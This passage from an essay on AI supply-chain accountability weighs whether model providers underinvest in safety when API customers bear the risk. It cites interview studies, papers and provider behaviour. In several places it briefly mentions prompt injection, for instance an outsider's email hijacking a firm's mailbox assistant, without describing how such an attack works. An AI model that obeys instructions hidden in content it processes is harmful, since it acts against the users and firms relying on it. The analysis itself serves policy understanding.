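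One engineer who had built a translation system from existing open-source parts did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, and he expected whoever used his work to deal with any bias. "I believe that the final responsibility lies at the client's side," he told the researchers. He seemed to regard this as a fact about how software gets made, so they didn't think he was making excuses. Further along the chain, the leader of a team building virtual-reality software worried about depending on Facebook's platform but was glad that program managers kept him away from his product's users.

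Clients become harder to monitor as their number grows. One participant knew his current clients well and was confident that none of them did harm, but he didn't think anyone could keep track of 10,000 clients. A provider with millions of developers can hardly know what each has connected to its model.

The interviews were about ethics in general and predate most of today's API business. The sample was small and included only one woman, and the researchers found some participants through existing contacts. The study is good evidence of how engineers justify passing a problem on, but it can't show how common this is at the companies that now sell access to models, or whether those companies spend less on security as a result.

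In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, a conceptual paper with no measurements, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that companies in a supply chain often know little about those even one or two steps away. They call this limit the "accountability horizon". When something goes wrong, the customer may not be able to tell where the fault arose. Sometimes there is no single fault to find, as in the workplace chatbot that Neumann and Singh describe. If nobody can trace a failure to the provider, the provider has less to fear from it.

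Two more recent papers reach similar conclusions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that knowledge of risks stays with individual suppliers, most likely because of commercial confidentiality, and does not reach the user who is supposed to manage them. Sometimes the supplier doesn't know about the risk either. The paper proposes that the user remain mainly responsible, but that suppliers also bear responsibility according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists gaps between organisations among 20 themes describing how accountability for AI breaks down. Neither paper measures how much safety work goes undone.

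Better testing tools for customers could even add to the problem, because a provider could cite its customers' testing as a reason to do less of its own. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes a way for developers to test their own applications, and warns that this may unintentionally shift the burden of evaluation away from the companies that make the models. The mailbox firm should still test its assistant, because nobody else will.

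### Do customers and reputation already keep providers careful?

There is a serious case that providers have their own reasons to invest in safety. A bank that spends millions a year on a model can press its provider about security and switch to a competitor. Providers also sell their own assistants, so a model that is easy to hijack directly harms their reputation. Tsoy's model assumes that accidents do not harm the provider's reputation, so it leaves this out.

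Events of the past year support part of this argument. Claude Opus 5 resists prompt injection far better than Opus 4.8 did, although Anthropic's contracts make it liable for very little. Google has begun to publish an attack success rate, and Anthropic dropped its hidden safeguard on Fable 5 soon after users complained. It is unclear how much of this was due to customers, since competition, fear of regulation and the companies' own concern about safety could also have contributed. Still, these changes strongly suggest that providers do some work on safety even without liability.

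Widder and Nafus found that concern for reputation also affected decisions inside companies. One participant's employer cancelled a contract after press reports that the customer was using its software unethically, and he thought the owners had acted because profits were threatened. Others saw responsible AI as a way to win sales. But one participant suspected that executives used "ethical AI" as a buzzword, and another worried that raising ethical questions with every customer would drive customers away.

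Concern for reputation gives providers the most reason to invest in safety when people can see a failure and know who was responsible. People complained about Fable 5 after Anthropic had described the safeguard in its own system card. If a stranger's email hijacks the mailbox firm's assistant, the clients will blame the firm, which may never learn whether other models would have resisted the attack. Providers can also protect their own assistants with safeguards that API customers don't get, so their wish to avoid embarrassment doesn't always lead them to make the model itself more resistant.

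Large customers also have trouble judging models. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), a report on a meeting of software companies about supply-chain security, records that organisations find it hard to choose third-party models they can trust. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a provider depends only a little on each customer, while the customer may need the provider's service to run its business. A firm that spends €300 a month has almost no influence on the provider by leaving.

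Small firms can benefit from the demands of large ones. If a bank insists on a model that is more resistant to attack, and the provider retrains the model it sells to everyone, small firms get the improvement for free. But the bank may instead settle for a confidential briefing, a safeguard for its own use or a higher liability cap. Small firms get nothing from these, and the provider has satisfied the customer most able to press for more.
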